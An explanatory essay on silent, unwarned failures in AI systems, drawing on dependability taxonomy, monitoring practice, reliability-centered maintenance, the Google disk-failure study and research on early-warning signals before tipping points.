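# Silent degradation: AI failures that give no warning

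## What counts as a silent failure and what counts as a warning

An AI system fails silently when it produces no error message, alarm or other signal that reaches someone who could act on it. The system keeps running, but its output is wrong. Ordinary software can fail this way too, but often a server crashes or a program stops with an error. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* contrasts such visible failures with a demand-forecasting model that keeps issuing forecasts after they have become wildly inaccurate. People who run these systems want to know about a failure when it happens and would much rather know beforehand, but whether advance warning is possible is a separate question.

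### The parts of an AI system

A model is a program whose behavior comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Most of the models discussed here are language models, which take in text and produce text. A model alone cannot open a file or send an email. It needs a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools and handles its output. A model and its harness together form an agent, which carries out a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, points out that testing an agent means testing both the model and the harness.

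An evaluation is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for grading the results. A monitor is any automatic check on a system in use, from a counter of error messages to a second model that grades the system's answers.

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that answers employees' questions about company rules. A search tool finds the relevant file, and a model writes an answer from it. In March the company cuts the deadline for travel claims from 60 days to 30. On a Monday in May, a technician moves the files to a new server and mistakenly points the search tool at a folder of old copies. On Wednesday an employee asks how long she has to claim for a trip. The assistant replies "60 days" and links to the old copy.

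### From fault to failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the Monday-to-Wednesday case, the wrong folder setting is the fault, the old text in the model's input is the error, and the answer "60 days" is the failure.

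The fault was present all of Tuesday but did no harm, because that day's questions concerned rules that had not changed since the old copies were made. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant; Wednesday's question activated it. An error does not always lead to a failure, either. If the employee had asked only which form to use, the old deadline would have been in the model's input but not in its answer.

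The chain also continues from one system to the next, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. When the search tool returned a superseded file, the tool failed, and that failure was a fault in the assistant. The assistant's wrong answer then became a fault in the employee's plans. Whether a signal came "before the failure" therefore depends on which system's failure is meant. A broken search tool is a failure for the team that runs the search, but for the team that runs the assistant it is a precursor, a measurable change that comes before the failure.

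Correct service means doing what the system is for, which may differ from what its specification requires. If the specification only required a matching file within two seconds, the search tool met it on Wednesday. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people sometimes recognize one only from its consequences. This is common with AI systems, because few organizations can write down in advance what a right answer to every question looks like. Even the record of what an agent did may not show whether it succeeded. In Anthropic's example, an agent's final message is that a flight is booked, but whether it succeeded depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

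(A trap for anyone who goes back to the older literature: there, "silent failure" means that a system delivers no output at all. A failure without a signal is an "unsignaled" one.)

### Before the failure and at the failure

"It failed without warning" can mean that nothing measurable pointed to the failure in advance. It can also mean that no error or alarm appeared when the failure came. People run these together, but either can be true without the other. The document assistant could fail in all four ways:

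| | Error or alarm at the failure (loud) | No error or alarm at the failure (silent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign seen beforehand (warned)** | The search tool's disk fills up over a week, and a chart shows it. Searches then return "disk full". | The nightly copy of new files takes longer every week, and a chart shows it. One night it does not finish, and searches return old files. |
| **No sign seen beforehand (unwarned)** | An administrator deletes the search index by mistake. Every search returns an error. | The file server misses a single request, and the search tool takes that file from an old archive instead. |

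Each cell has examples in real systems. The filling disk is a standard one. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company monitors its own services, uses the forecast that a database will run out of disk space in four hours as its example of an impending problem. The slow accumulation of round-off errors, which Avižienis and colleagues list under "software aging", can cause a failure that is both warned and silent. Anyone who compares the program's results with a reference can see the discrepancy grow, but when a result is finally too inaccurate to use, it arrives in the same format as the good ones before it.

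The mistyped command at Amazon Web Services caused a loud failure that came without warning. *Robust AI* recounts that in February 2017 an engineer entered a wrong command during routine maintenance and shut down servers on which many other services depended. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, stopped responding, which users could hardly miss. No reading from the servers a minute earlier would have shown that the failure was coming.

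*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a failure that was silent and came without warning. Wu runs a personal-assistant agent and wrote up 22 silent incidents from eight weeks of use. In one of them, a nightly job gathered findings from about 290 notes and passed them to a language model, which wrote a digest. A malformed character in one text broke a request, and a logging bug then put the error messages where the findings should have been. The model turned these messages into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). No alarm went off, every test passed, and the user received the analysis as the day's routine digest.

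A warning can come only moments before a failure. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to a single answer, separating whether the output is wrong from whether the process behind it gave any detectable signal before the model committed to it. A harness could hold back a wrong answer if there was such a signal.

### Slow, sudden and merely imperfect

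Whether a failure is silent or gives a warning doesn't depend on how quickly it develops. Gradual degradation may be easy to see, as when a service gets a little slower every day until people complain. A sudden failure may have had a precursor for weeks, as when a disk gradually fills up but works normally until it reaches 100% and stops accepting data.

Ordinary error at a known rate is harder to distinguish from silent failure. Suppose the document assistant gets 4 answers in 100 wrong, and the company has measured and accepted that rate. Each wrong answer is a failure, usually a silent one, but the assistant is performing as well as the company expected. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "dependability failure" only when failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Silent degradation is often a failure of this kind. For example, the error rate might rise from 4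 in 100 to 9 in 100 without any single answer looking different from before.

Such a shift can be hard to detect even when people grade the answers. Suppose the company grades 100 answers a week and raises an alarm at seven or more mistakes. If mistakes are independent, a healthy assistant triggers the alarm in about one week in nine, and the degraded one fails to trigger it in about one week in five. A larger sample would improve both figures but require more grading.

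Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined wrong repairs by coding agents and found that an agent given the same task five times produced nearly the same wrong repair each time. Asking again and comparing the answers can catch a random slip, but it would miss a consistent misreading because the answers would agree.

### What ordinary health figures measure

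Google recommends monitoring four things in any user-facing service: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how full the system is). On Wednesday all four were normal for the document assistant. The search took its usual fraction of a second and returned status code 200, the web's code for success. None of these figures depends on whether the file gives the deadline as 30 days or 60. Google acknowledges that a response can carry the success code and still have the wrong content, and that only end-to-end tests of the system can detect this.

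*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates operational monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. Functionality monitoring requires correct answers to compare the system's output with, and the report notes that after release these are often late, costly or missing. For the document assistant, somebody would have had to keep a list of correct deadlines and update it in March.

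An agent between the tool and the user can't be relied on to catch errors that the tool doesn't report. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. They also acted as if there was a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

Wu's system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks, and they kept passing through most of the 22 incidents. This is partly a selection effect, since a problem the tests caught never became a silent incident. A more informative finding is that a person noticed the problem in roughly 70% of cases by reading the output as a user would.

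### Why a missing warning proves little

A failure that comes without warning may still have been foreseeable, though people usually conclude that it wasn't. A warning can be missing in three ways, which call for different remedies.

A precursor may exist without anyone measuring it. *Robust AI* quotes a 2015 US Federal Aviation Administration directive about the Boeing 787. If the aircraft's four main generator control units were switched on at the same time, all four would go into a protective mode together after 248 days of continuous power and cut off all alternating-current power. The precursor was the number of days since the units were switched on. Anyone could have counted them, but nobody had a reason to until somebody found the bug. On a closer look, Wu's "platform crisis" also had an unmeasured precursor. Before the model wrote its digest, the store of findings had filled up with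 error messages, which a search for "HTTP Error" would have found. The search would have given only a short warning, but enough time for software to stop the job.

In other cases, somebody measured the precursor but nobody acted on it. A component in Wu's system could not find a file it needed and fell back to a cruder mode for five days. It logged the fallback, but no one read the entry. Carelessness is rarely the whole explanation. Google describes a period when alerts about Bigtable, one of its storage systems, fired so often that engineers spent their time sorting through them and frequently missed the problems that affected users. Fewer and better alerts helped where more measurement would not have.

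Lastly, there may have been nothing to measure. The mistyped command at Amazon and the file server that misses one request are nearly pure examples of this.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that this last group exists for AI agents. It argues that "no silent failure is instant" because each is a sum of deviations too small to set off an alarm, and becomes detectable only when enough of them have accumulated. If that were right, every silent failure would have a precursor that a sensitive enough instrument could detect. But the paper seems to confuse how long a failure takes to happen with how long people take to notice it. The first answer drawn from an outdated file is exactly as wrong as the hundredth, and the later answers add evidence of a failure that has already occurred.

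Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether a failure had no warning signs or had signs that nobody measured. In Wu's longest incident, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. For weeks the diagnostic tools found nothing because the operating system was blocking them too, and the software recorded their empty output as "normal". Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and judged that the existing checks could have prevented none of them and given partial early warning of two. In 12 cases, the problem was in an aspect of the system that no check had ever covered. This is one operator's judgment of one system. Those 12 incidents may have had no warning signs, but without a check, nobody was in a position to know.

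A precursor is also useless if it comes too late to act on. Maintenance engineers plan inspections around the P-F interval, the time between when a developing failure becomes detectable and when it occurs. A check of file dates would have found the document assistant's wrong folder at any time in the day and a half from Monday evening to Wednesday. A system that handles thousands of requests a minute can do a great deal of damage in far less time. Hours may be the wrong unit for AI, and *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests measuring an algorithm's life by the number of times it runs.

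For each kind of AI failure, we have to ask whether a measurable change comes first, whether it comes early enough to act on, and whether an alarm based on that change would be right often enough for people to keep responding to it. If the answer to any of these is no, we can only ask how to limit the harm.

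## How maintenance engineers decide whether a failure can be foreseen

Maintenance engineers have studied whether failures can be foreseen in aircraft, ships and factory machinery since the 1960s. Under a method called reliability-centered maintenance, they consider one way of failing at a time and ask whether an inspection could catch it while it is still developing. Before this, they relied mostly on age and overhauled machines to prevent failures, assuming that older machines were closer to failing, which turned out to be wrong for most equipment.

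### Why age is a poor guide

In a scheduled overhaul, a workshop takes a component apart after a fixed number of operating hours and renews it, whatever its condition. By 1961 the US aviation regulator and the airlines had come to doubt that more frequent overhauls were the right response to continued failures. Their joint task force concluded that "reliability and overhaul time control are not necessarily directly associated topics", according to Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*.

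F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines made the full argument in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a 1978 report for the US Defense Department. In passages that NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) reprints, they explain that the airlines' overhauls didn't control the failure rate because many items were no more likely to fail when old than when young, not because the overhauls were too rare or too careless. An age limit on such items can't do much to prevent failures.

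Maintenance engineers use the conditional probability of failure, which is the chance that an item that has reached a certain age will fail in the next year (or the next thousand hours). Suppose 1,000 pumps enter service, 100 fail in their first year, and 90 of the remaining 900 fail in their second. Fewer pumps failed in the second year, but the conditional probability was 10% in both. A pump that has survived its first year is therefore no more likely to fail in the next year than a new one, and replacing it would waste money.

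Nowlan and Heap distinguished six patterns in how this probability changes with age. NASA gives the share of items that followed each pattern in United's data and in two later studies:

| Chance of failure as the item ages | United Airlines, 1968 | Broberg, 1973 | US Navy, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High when new, then low, then a sharp rise (the "bathtub curve") | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Level or slowly rising, then a sharp rise | 2% | 1% | 17% |
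| Slow rise throughout, with no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Constant at all ages | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| High when new, then constant or slowly rising | 68% | 66% | 29% |

The bathtub curve, which engineers had long taken for the normal life of a machine, fits only 3% or 4% of items. Only two failure patterns include an age at which wear-out sets in, and together they cover 6% of United's items. In the airline's most common pattern, components were most likely to fail when new. Overhauling such a component can do harm, because it returns the component to that early period. NASA says this happens in many cases.

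The percentages depend on what equipment people study and how they treat it. In the Navy's data, 20% of items had a wear-out age, which Reliabilityweb attributes partly to corrosion at sea. Fewer items failed when new, probably because the Navy runs its equipment in before putting it into service. The sorting also involves judgment, because "unrelated to age" means that the relation is too weak to act on. When Navy engineers later drew such curves for submarine components, they did not count a component as wearing out if its failure rate would take 33 years to climb from 10% to 20% a year.

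Tires, brake pads and compressor blades are simple parts with a fairly direct link between age and failure, and NASA still allows age limits for them. But even when failures increase with age, an overhaul isn't guaranteed to help. The submarine engineers found an air dehydrator that failed more often as it aged, compared overhauled units with new ones, and concluded that another overhaul would gain them little.

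### Random does not mean without warning

In the age studies, "random" means only that an item's age doesn't help to predict its failure. The item may still change in some measurable way before it fails, so a random failure can have warning signs.

NASA illustrates the first half of this with 30 identical ball bearings, which engineers ran on test machines until each failed from metal fatigue. The bearings' lives varied so widely that no replacement age would have worked well. An owner who replaced every bearing early enough to save the shortest-lived one would have thrown away most of the useful life of the others. But vibration can reveal the condition of an individual bearing, whatever its age. DoD's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2024), the department's current manual on the method, lists vibration monitoring among the standard ways to look for a developing failure. (NASA's chart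 shows only how long each bearing lasted, so it can't tell us how many of the 30 would have given such a sign.)

The US Navy's maintenance plan for Trident submarines called for replacing the hydraulic cylinders in the torpedo tubes every 160 months. An engineer plotted the failures of the cylinders that operate the tubes' slide valves and found no correlation with age. The usual problem was leaking hydraulic fluid. Crews were already testing the cylinders' pressure and cycle time, and according to Reliabilityweb these tests could detect deterioration early enough for a repair. The engineer removed the 160-month replacement from the plan, a change that was expected to save $2.3 million over the submarines' lives.

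The evidence that the tests come early enough is weaker than that figure suggests. Only one of the recorded cylinder problems on the slide valves was a loss of function, so there were hardly any cases in which a test could have come too late. The records also can't show what happens at ages that no component has reached, which is why the Navy speaks of avoided costs and not yet of savings.

### How much notice an inspection gives

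Maintenance engineers call the detectable sign of a coming failure a potential failure, or P. The functional failure, F, is the point at which the item no longer does what its user needs. The P-F interval is the gap between the two, which engineers may measure in miles or operating cycles instead of days.

Suppose a pump's bearing begins to vibrate measurably 60 days before it seizes, and a technician measures the vibration every 30 days. In the worst case, the vibration becomes measurable just after a visit, so the technician finds it 30 days later and has 30 days left for the repair. With better timing, up to 60 days remain. The guaranteed notice is the P-F interval (the time from the first detectable sign to failure, here 60 days) minus the inspection interval. If a new bearing takes 45 days to arrive, the technician has to visit every 15 days.

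DoD sets four conditions for an inspection of this kind, which it calls an on-condition task:

1. An inspection can detect the potential failure.
2. The P-F interval is relatively consistent.
3. It is practical to inspect at intervals shorter than the P-F interval.
4. The P-F interval is long enough for someone to act on the warning.

The inspection must also be worth doing, which means it reduces the risk to a tolerable level or saves more than it costs.

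The second condition is easy to underrate. Suppose a bearing usually gives 60 days' notice but sometimes only 20. With a visit every 30 days, about a third of those fast failures would begin and end between visits, and would seem to the owner to come without warning. An average P-F interval is therefore a poor basis for a schedule. Reliabilityweb's *RCM* states the fourth condition in terms of the "net" P-F interval, which is the time left after somebody finds the problem.

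The pump example also assumes that the technician never overlooks the vibration. In the worst case, a technician who misses it on day 30 does not check again until day 60, when the bearing seizes. DoD's own example leaves more room for error. It assumes that a brake pad worn to a sixteenth of an inch can last another 40,000 miles before braking suffers, and suggests an inspection every 10,000 miles. An inspector could overlook the worn pad twice and still find it in time.

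P, the point at which a developing failure becomes detectable, depends partly on the instrument. NASA points out that deterioration can rarely be detected the moment it begins. A more sensitive vibration sensor would lengthen the P-F interval without any change to the bearing. Engineers can therefore say whether a failure has a precursor only for a given inspection.

NASA warns that an item's resistance to failure often falls exponentially toward the end, so the final collapse comes "almost without warning" even after a slow early decline. It recommends shortening the interval between measurements to a third or a quarter of its previous length once a reading passes the alert level. Quarterly vibration readings, for example, would then be taken every three or four weeks.

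### From a warning to a forecast

Engineers can establish by inspection that a failure is coming. In prognostics and health management (PHM), they also try to estimate when it will happen. For this they need a measurable quantity that tracks the damage, called a condition indicator, and a threshold at which they count the item as failed. The remaining useful life is the time until the damage crosses that threshold.

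For a tire, the condition indicator could be tread depth. If 5 mm of tread is left, the owner's limit is 2 mm, and the tire loses 1 mm every 10,000 km, its remaining useful life is 30,000 km. But the rate of wear depends on future roads and loads. If the tire could lose anywhere from 0.75 to 1.5 mm per 10,000 km, it has between 20,000 and 40,000 km left. Goebel, Vachtsevanos and Orchard, in *Prognostics*, insist on stating this range because a single figure gives the user little to act on. They also advise setting the threshold short of complete destruction, as the owner does by replacing the tire at 2 mm instead of zero.

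Goebel and colleagues divide the methods into two families. In health-based prognostics, the system first detects a fault and then predicts how it will grow. In usage-based prognostics, engineers estimate remaining life from past and expected use, even if there is no sign of a fault. For example, a usage-based method could predict when the Boeing 787's generator control units will shut down by counting the days since they were switched on.

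Goebel and colleagues worked through a health-based example with an electric motor that drives parts of an aircraft. They listed the ways the motor and its attached parts could fail, and chose one, the breakdown of insulation between neighboring turns of wire in the winding. When this insulation weakens, current flows directly between the turns, causing a short circuit. The researchers deliberately created such faults in a test motor, calculated four condition indicators from its voltage and current, and trained a neural network to estimate the size of the short circuit from these indicators.

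To forecast failure from the current damage, they used particle filtering with a physical model in which insulation decays faster as the winding gets hotter. The computer keeps many estimates of the insulation's state and gives more weight to those that fit each new measurement. It then runs every estimate forward to the failure zone, and the spread of arrival times is the forecast.

In the experiment, the forecast gave more than seven hours' notice. That is a good result for a test bench, where the researchers knew which fault to expect because they had introduced it. The same forecast would not help predict a worn bearing or a broken position sensor, both of which had higher failure rates than the motor in the researchers' analysis. Based on the failure rates they list for the four main components, even a perfect forecast of motor failures would cover less than a quarter of the total.

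Engineers grade forecasts of failure by how early they become reliable. The prognostic horizon is the time left before failure when the predictions first come within a chosen margin of the truth. A stricter test requires the forecast to improve as the failure approaches. If the margin is 20% of the time remaining, then with 50 days to go the system must predict between 40 and 60. A forecast that becomes accurate only in the last hour would fail both tests if a repair takes a day.

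Demand for this kind of forecast is growing. *U.S. Navy pushing predictive maintenance, data analytics to improve fleet readiness* (Military Embedded Systems, April 2026) reported that the Navy was extending predictive maintenance across its submarines and surface ships.

### Hidden failures

Some failures make no difference to anyone when they happen. A smoke detector with a dead battery looks the same as a working one until there is a fire. Maintenance engineers call this a hidden failure, because nobody notices the loss of the detector's protective function until something else goes wrong.

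All hidden failures are silent, but many silent failures aren't hidden in this sense. For example, the document assistant that cited an outdated travel deadline was giving users wrong answers that any of them could have checked. The 60 days of failed backups in Wu's assistant were a hidden failure, because a missing backup does no harm until somebody needs to restore a file.

Redundancy makes hidden failures more common. As Nowlan and Heap observed, aircraft designers protect essential functions by providing a second source for each. This makes flying safer, but one of the two sources can fail while the aircraft continues to fly normally.

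If a protective device deteriorates gradually, an inspection may catch the problem before the device fails. Otherwise, DoD prescribes a failure-finding task, such as pressing the test button on a smoke detector. The test shows whether the detector has already failed, but it can't predict a failure. How often to run it depends on how much time without protection the owner will accept.

### Strong signals that miss most failures

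An inspection that meets all four of DoD's conditions and gives plenty of notice may still miss most failures, because a machine can fail in many ways and the inspection looks for only one of them. In *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (2007), the Google engineers Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso measured how large this problem was for hard disks by analyzing more than 100,000 consumer-grade drives in Google's data centers.

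Almost every hard disk records data about its own condition under a standard called SMART (Self-Monitoring Analysis and Reporting Technology). Google's software collected these records, along with temperatures and workloads, and a study compared nine months of this data with the company's repair records. The study counted a drive as failed if a technician replaced it during a repair. The technicians didn't use the SMART data to decide which drives to replace, so the SMART signals could not have caused the replacements they seemed to predict.

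Four of the signals stood out:

| Signal | Share of drives showing it | Increase in the risk of failure within 60 days of the first count |
|---|---|---|
| Scan error: a background check finds an error on the disk surface | under 2% | 39 times |
| Offline reallocation: after a background check, the drive moves a damaged sector to a spare area | about 4% | over 21 times |
| Probational count: the drive marks a sector as suspect | about 2% | 16 times |
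| Reallocation: the drive moves a damaged sector to a spare area for any reason | about 9% | over 14 times |

These associations are very strong, but over 56% of the failed drives had shown none of the four signals, so a model that used only those signals could never have predicted even half of the failures. Pinheiro and colleagues then added all the other SMART readings except temperature, and over 36% of the failed drives still had a count of zero on every signal. That figure understates how many failures gave no useful warning, because the extra readings included a type of error that more than 72% of all drives had, and an alarm that went off for most healthy drives would be useless.

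A signal can multiply the risk by 39 and still miss most failures because few drives ever show it. Suppose that 1 drive in 100 has had a scan error, and that 3 in 1,000 of the other drives fail within 60 days. In a fleet of 10,000, about 30 of the 9,900 drives without an error will fail. Of the 100 drives with one, about 12 will fail, which is 39 times the rate. The signal covers 12 of the 42 failures, a little over a quarter. In general, if a share *p* of the drives shows the signal and those drives are *R* times as likely to fail as the rest, then

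coverage = *pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*)

If only 1% of drives showed a signal, and those drives accounted for 90% of failures, they would be almost 900 times as likely to fail as the others.

By the same arithmetic, most alarms are premature. In the example, 88 of the 100 drives with a scan error are still working after two months. In Google's fleet, a little over 70% of drives survived the first eight months after a scan error. Replacing every drive at its first error would have thrown away many that had a good deal of life left.

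Earlier, smaller studies tried to predict drive failures from the same kind of data. Pinheiro and colleagues report that the best of these models caught about 30% of failing drives, with a false alarm rate of about 0.2%. Because healthy drives vastly outnumber failing ones, the models still raised between 20 and 43 false alarms for every 100 drives that failed. If a model caught 30 of those 100, between two fifths and three fifths of its alarms were false.

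Temperature was an even worse indicator, although heat is a plausible cause of failure and earlier work had suggested that an extra 15°C could nearly double the failure rate. In Google's data centers, cooler drives failed more often than moderately warm ones, and heat seemed to matter only at the top of the temperature range and in older drives.

The study can't settle whether the drives that gave no signal really failed without a precursor. Pinheiro and colleagues thought that slow performance or signals from the operating system might reveal more, in which case some of these drives had precursors that the study didn't measure. Some of the drives may not have been broken at all. A bad cable or controller can make a good disk look faulty, and in one earlier study, examiners found nothing wrong with 20% to 30% of supposedly failed drives. Either way, the person running the server had a failure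 with no warning in the disk's own record.

Pinheiro and colleagues concluded that SMART data alone would probably never predict the failure of individual drives well, but could still help a company judge the reliability of a whole fleet. A rough total of expected failures is enough for ordering next quarter's spare disks, but someone with a single copy of a file needs to know about one particular disk. A signal that strongly predicts failure but appears before few failures can be dangerous for that person if they take its absence to mean the disk is safe.

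### What the method needs

Engineers can forecast a failure well when they understand how the damage grows. The forecast for the motor winding depended on knowing how quickly heat destroys insulation. Where the physics is too complicated, Goebel and colleagues recommend learning the pattern from data, but this requires records of the readings that led up to past failures. Such records can be scarce because a workshop that repairs every machine at the first sign of trouble never finds out how long the machine would have lasted.

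DoD accepts that engineers often lack the data when they first plan maintenance for new equipment. Without it, they rely on expert judgment, inspect more often than is probably necessary, and adjust the intervals as they gain experience. This works if the early failures are survivable and the equipment stays in service long enough for anyone to learn from them.

Deciding whether a failure can be foreseen also takes records from many similar units. Disks fail rarely and for many reasons, so a company with 50 of them would learn almost nothing from its own records. Even Google had trouble isolating the effect of age on its drives, because it had bought different models in different years. Its three-year-old drives failed at a rate of over 8.6% a year, against 1.7% for drives in their first year, but Pinheiro and colleagues thought the difference had more to do with the models than with aging.

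Finally, the design and the conditions of use must stay the same. DoD tells engineers to revisit their analysis when either changes, because an interval that was safe for the old part may not be safe for its replacement. Still, knowledge of an old design sometimes applies to a new one. Google's fleet contained at least nine drive models from several manufacturers, and the link between the four strong signals and failure changed little from one model to the next. All of these drives stored data on spinning magnetic disks, and damage to the disk surface was a bad sign in any of them. It is much less clear that successive AI models have as much in common.

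## When theory predicts a warning before sudden change

Maintenance engineers learn what comes before a failure by watching many similar machines fail. Nobody can do that with the Earth's climate or a particular lake, so researchers who study such systems have looked for warning signs that would work without a record of past failures. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed that systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate may show the same signs as they approach a tipping point, the threshold beyond which a system abruptly shifts into a different state. In a passage that Discover's *just before collapse* quotes, they say only that the signs may help people judge whether such a shift is becoming more likely. If AI systems also showed these signs, an operator could get some warning without knowing what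 was about to go wrong.

### Why a system slows down before it tips

A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when tapped. If someone slowly flattens one side of the bowl, the marble takes longer to return after each successive tap, and once that side is flat, the marble rolls out. The lengthening return time is called critical slowing down.

Small random disturbances constantly affect real systems, so slower recovery shows up in ordinary readings. Old disturbances have not faded when new ones arrive, so they accumulate and the variance of the readings rises. Each reading also becomes more like the one before it, which raises the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between one reading and the next.

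A one-line model shows how large these effects are:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x is the system's distance from its resting state, and a is the share of that distance that remains one step later. The noise is a new random disturbance at each step, with variance s². At a = 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone after one step. The tipping point is a = 1, where disturbances never fade.

Multiplying x by a multiplies its variance by a², and the noise then adds s². Once the system has settled, its variance V is the same at every step, so V = a²V + s², which gives

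V = s²/(1 − a²)

The lag-1 autocorrelation in this model is simply a.

| a | Variance, in units of s² | Steps until half a disturbance has faded | Independent readings that 1,000 successive ones are worth when estimating the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | about 7 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 69 | 10 |

The variance grows fourfold between the first row and the second, then almost tenfold between the second and the third, so most of the increase comes late. The variance is also hard to estimate near the threshold, because successive readings are nearly identical. As the last column shows, 1,000 of them give about as much information about the variance as 10 independent ones, so an estimate is typically off by nearly half.

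Variance can also rise without any loss of stability. If the noise doubles in size, the variance quadruples, which is about the same increase as when a goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, therefore require both variance and autocorrelation to rise before they count a warning, because extra noise leaves the autocorrelation unchanged. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, simulated stable systems with a spell of extra noise alongside systems approaching a tipping point. In most cases, variance alone distinguished the two no better than chance. An AI service that attracts a more varied set of users could produce the same false alarm, because its quality scores would vary more even though the service was no less stable.

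### Three routes to a sudden change

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three ways for a marble to end up on the floor, and the flattening bowl is only one of them.

In the first, the system slowly loses stability, as the marble does when the bowl flattens. It reaches a bifurcation when its resting state disappears or becomes unstable. Theory predicts a warning before this happens, provided that conditions change slowly compared with the time the system needs to recover.

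A random shock can also push a stable system into a different state. The bowl keeps its shape, but one hard knock, or an unlucky series of small ones, sends the marble over the rim. Recovery was normal until then, so there was no slowing to detect. Ditlevsen and Johnsen think the abrupt climate jumps of the last ice age happened this way. In a detailed Greenland ice core record, they found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of the jumps. The mistyped command at Amazon was also a shock to the system.

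Finally, outside conditions can change too fast for the system to follow, as when someone slides the bowl sideways and the marble lags behind. Suppose a system closes half the gap to its resting point every day, and tips if the gap exceeds 10 units. If the resting point moves 4 units a day, the gap grows toward 8 and stays there. If it moves 6 units a day, the gap is 6 on the first day, 9 on the second and 10.5 on the third, and the system tips. The system still closed half the gap every day, so a never changed. Someone who knew the resting point could have seen the gap grow, but the variance and autocorrelation of the fluctuations would have given no warning.

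A slightly faster change in conditions can be enough to tip a system. Ashwin and colleagues tested this in a simple climate model. At a rate setting of 0.18 per year the temperature returned to its equilibrium, but at 0.19 it ran away. They expect that methods like the usual ones could predict some cases of this kind, mainly those in which conditions drift at a steady speed. They see no reason to rely on the usual signals in general, because a shock or a rapid change can tip a system without any loss of stability.

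### Warnings that appear only in hindsight

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found a version of the prosecutor's fallacy in research on tipping points. The fallacy appeared in a California criminal case, in which an expert witness calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts treated this as proof of guilt, although several people in a city of millions might have matched. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

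Researchers often test a warning signal on historical collapses. They might find, for example, that the variance in a lake's records rose before it collapsed. To know how often a collapse follows the signal, they also need to know how often healthy lakes show it. Suppose that 10 lakes in 1,000 collapse, and that the signal appears in 8 of those 10 but also in a fifth of the healthy ones. In a study of only the collapsed lakes, the signal would have a success rate of 80%. A manager who acted on every signal would respond to 206 lakes, of which 8 were in danger, and would be right about 4% of the time.

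Studying only the cases that ended in collapse can even create a warning signal where there was none. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so the population never lost stability, but in 266 runs it died out by chance. Just before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise than in the runs as a whole. This happens because a population can escape the pull back toward its normal size only through a quick series of steps in the same direction, which has high variance and autocorrelation.

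Another researcher suggested using this pattern to forecast collapses caused by chance. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied that the pattern accompanies any large excursion. They produced it in a system that has only one stable state and so cannot tip.

Incident reports about AI can lead to the same mistake, because people write them about systems that broke. An investigator who finds that an agent's scores became erratic in the week before a breakdown should also count the erratic weeks that were not followed by one. The Google disk study could measure how well its signals predicted failure because it included the drives that kept working.

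### How the signals have performed

Laboratory measurements confirm the theory. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, tested it on a laser, which begins to emit light when the power supplied to it passes a threshold. They disturbed the laser with very short pulses and timed how long its response lasted, averaging over many pulses because single responses varied widely. With the power held steady, the response lasted longest at the threshold, as the theory predicts.

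It was harder to get a warning from the laser. Pulses of one microsecond gave no sign of the threshold while the laser was still below it, but pulses of 2.5 microseconds did. The type of disturbance also mattered. Earlier experimenters had varied the supplied power and seen no slowing, because changing the power below the threshold does not disturb the light. When Marconi and colleagues raised the power quickly, the longest response came after the laser had already passed the threshold.

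*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports the most encouraging result from outside the laboratory. Researchers added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but the researchers had chosen to destabilize it slowly.

Human epilepsy is a less favorable case. Several groups had reported critical slowing down before seizures. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, checked this with 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients, who had 105 seizures in that time. They compared the hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, then repeated the comparison with shuffled seizure times to see what chance would produce. About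 one recording site in seven passed this test, and most of those sites pointed to a "critical speeding up". Much of the variation in both signals followed the daily cycle of sleep and waking. (Traffic to an AI service has a daily cycle too.)

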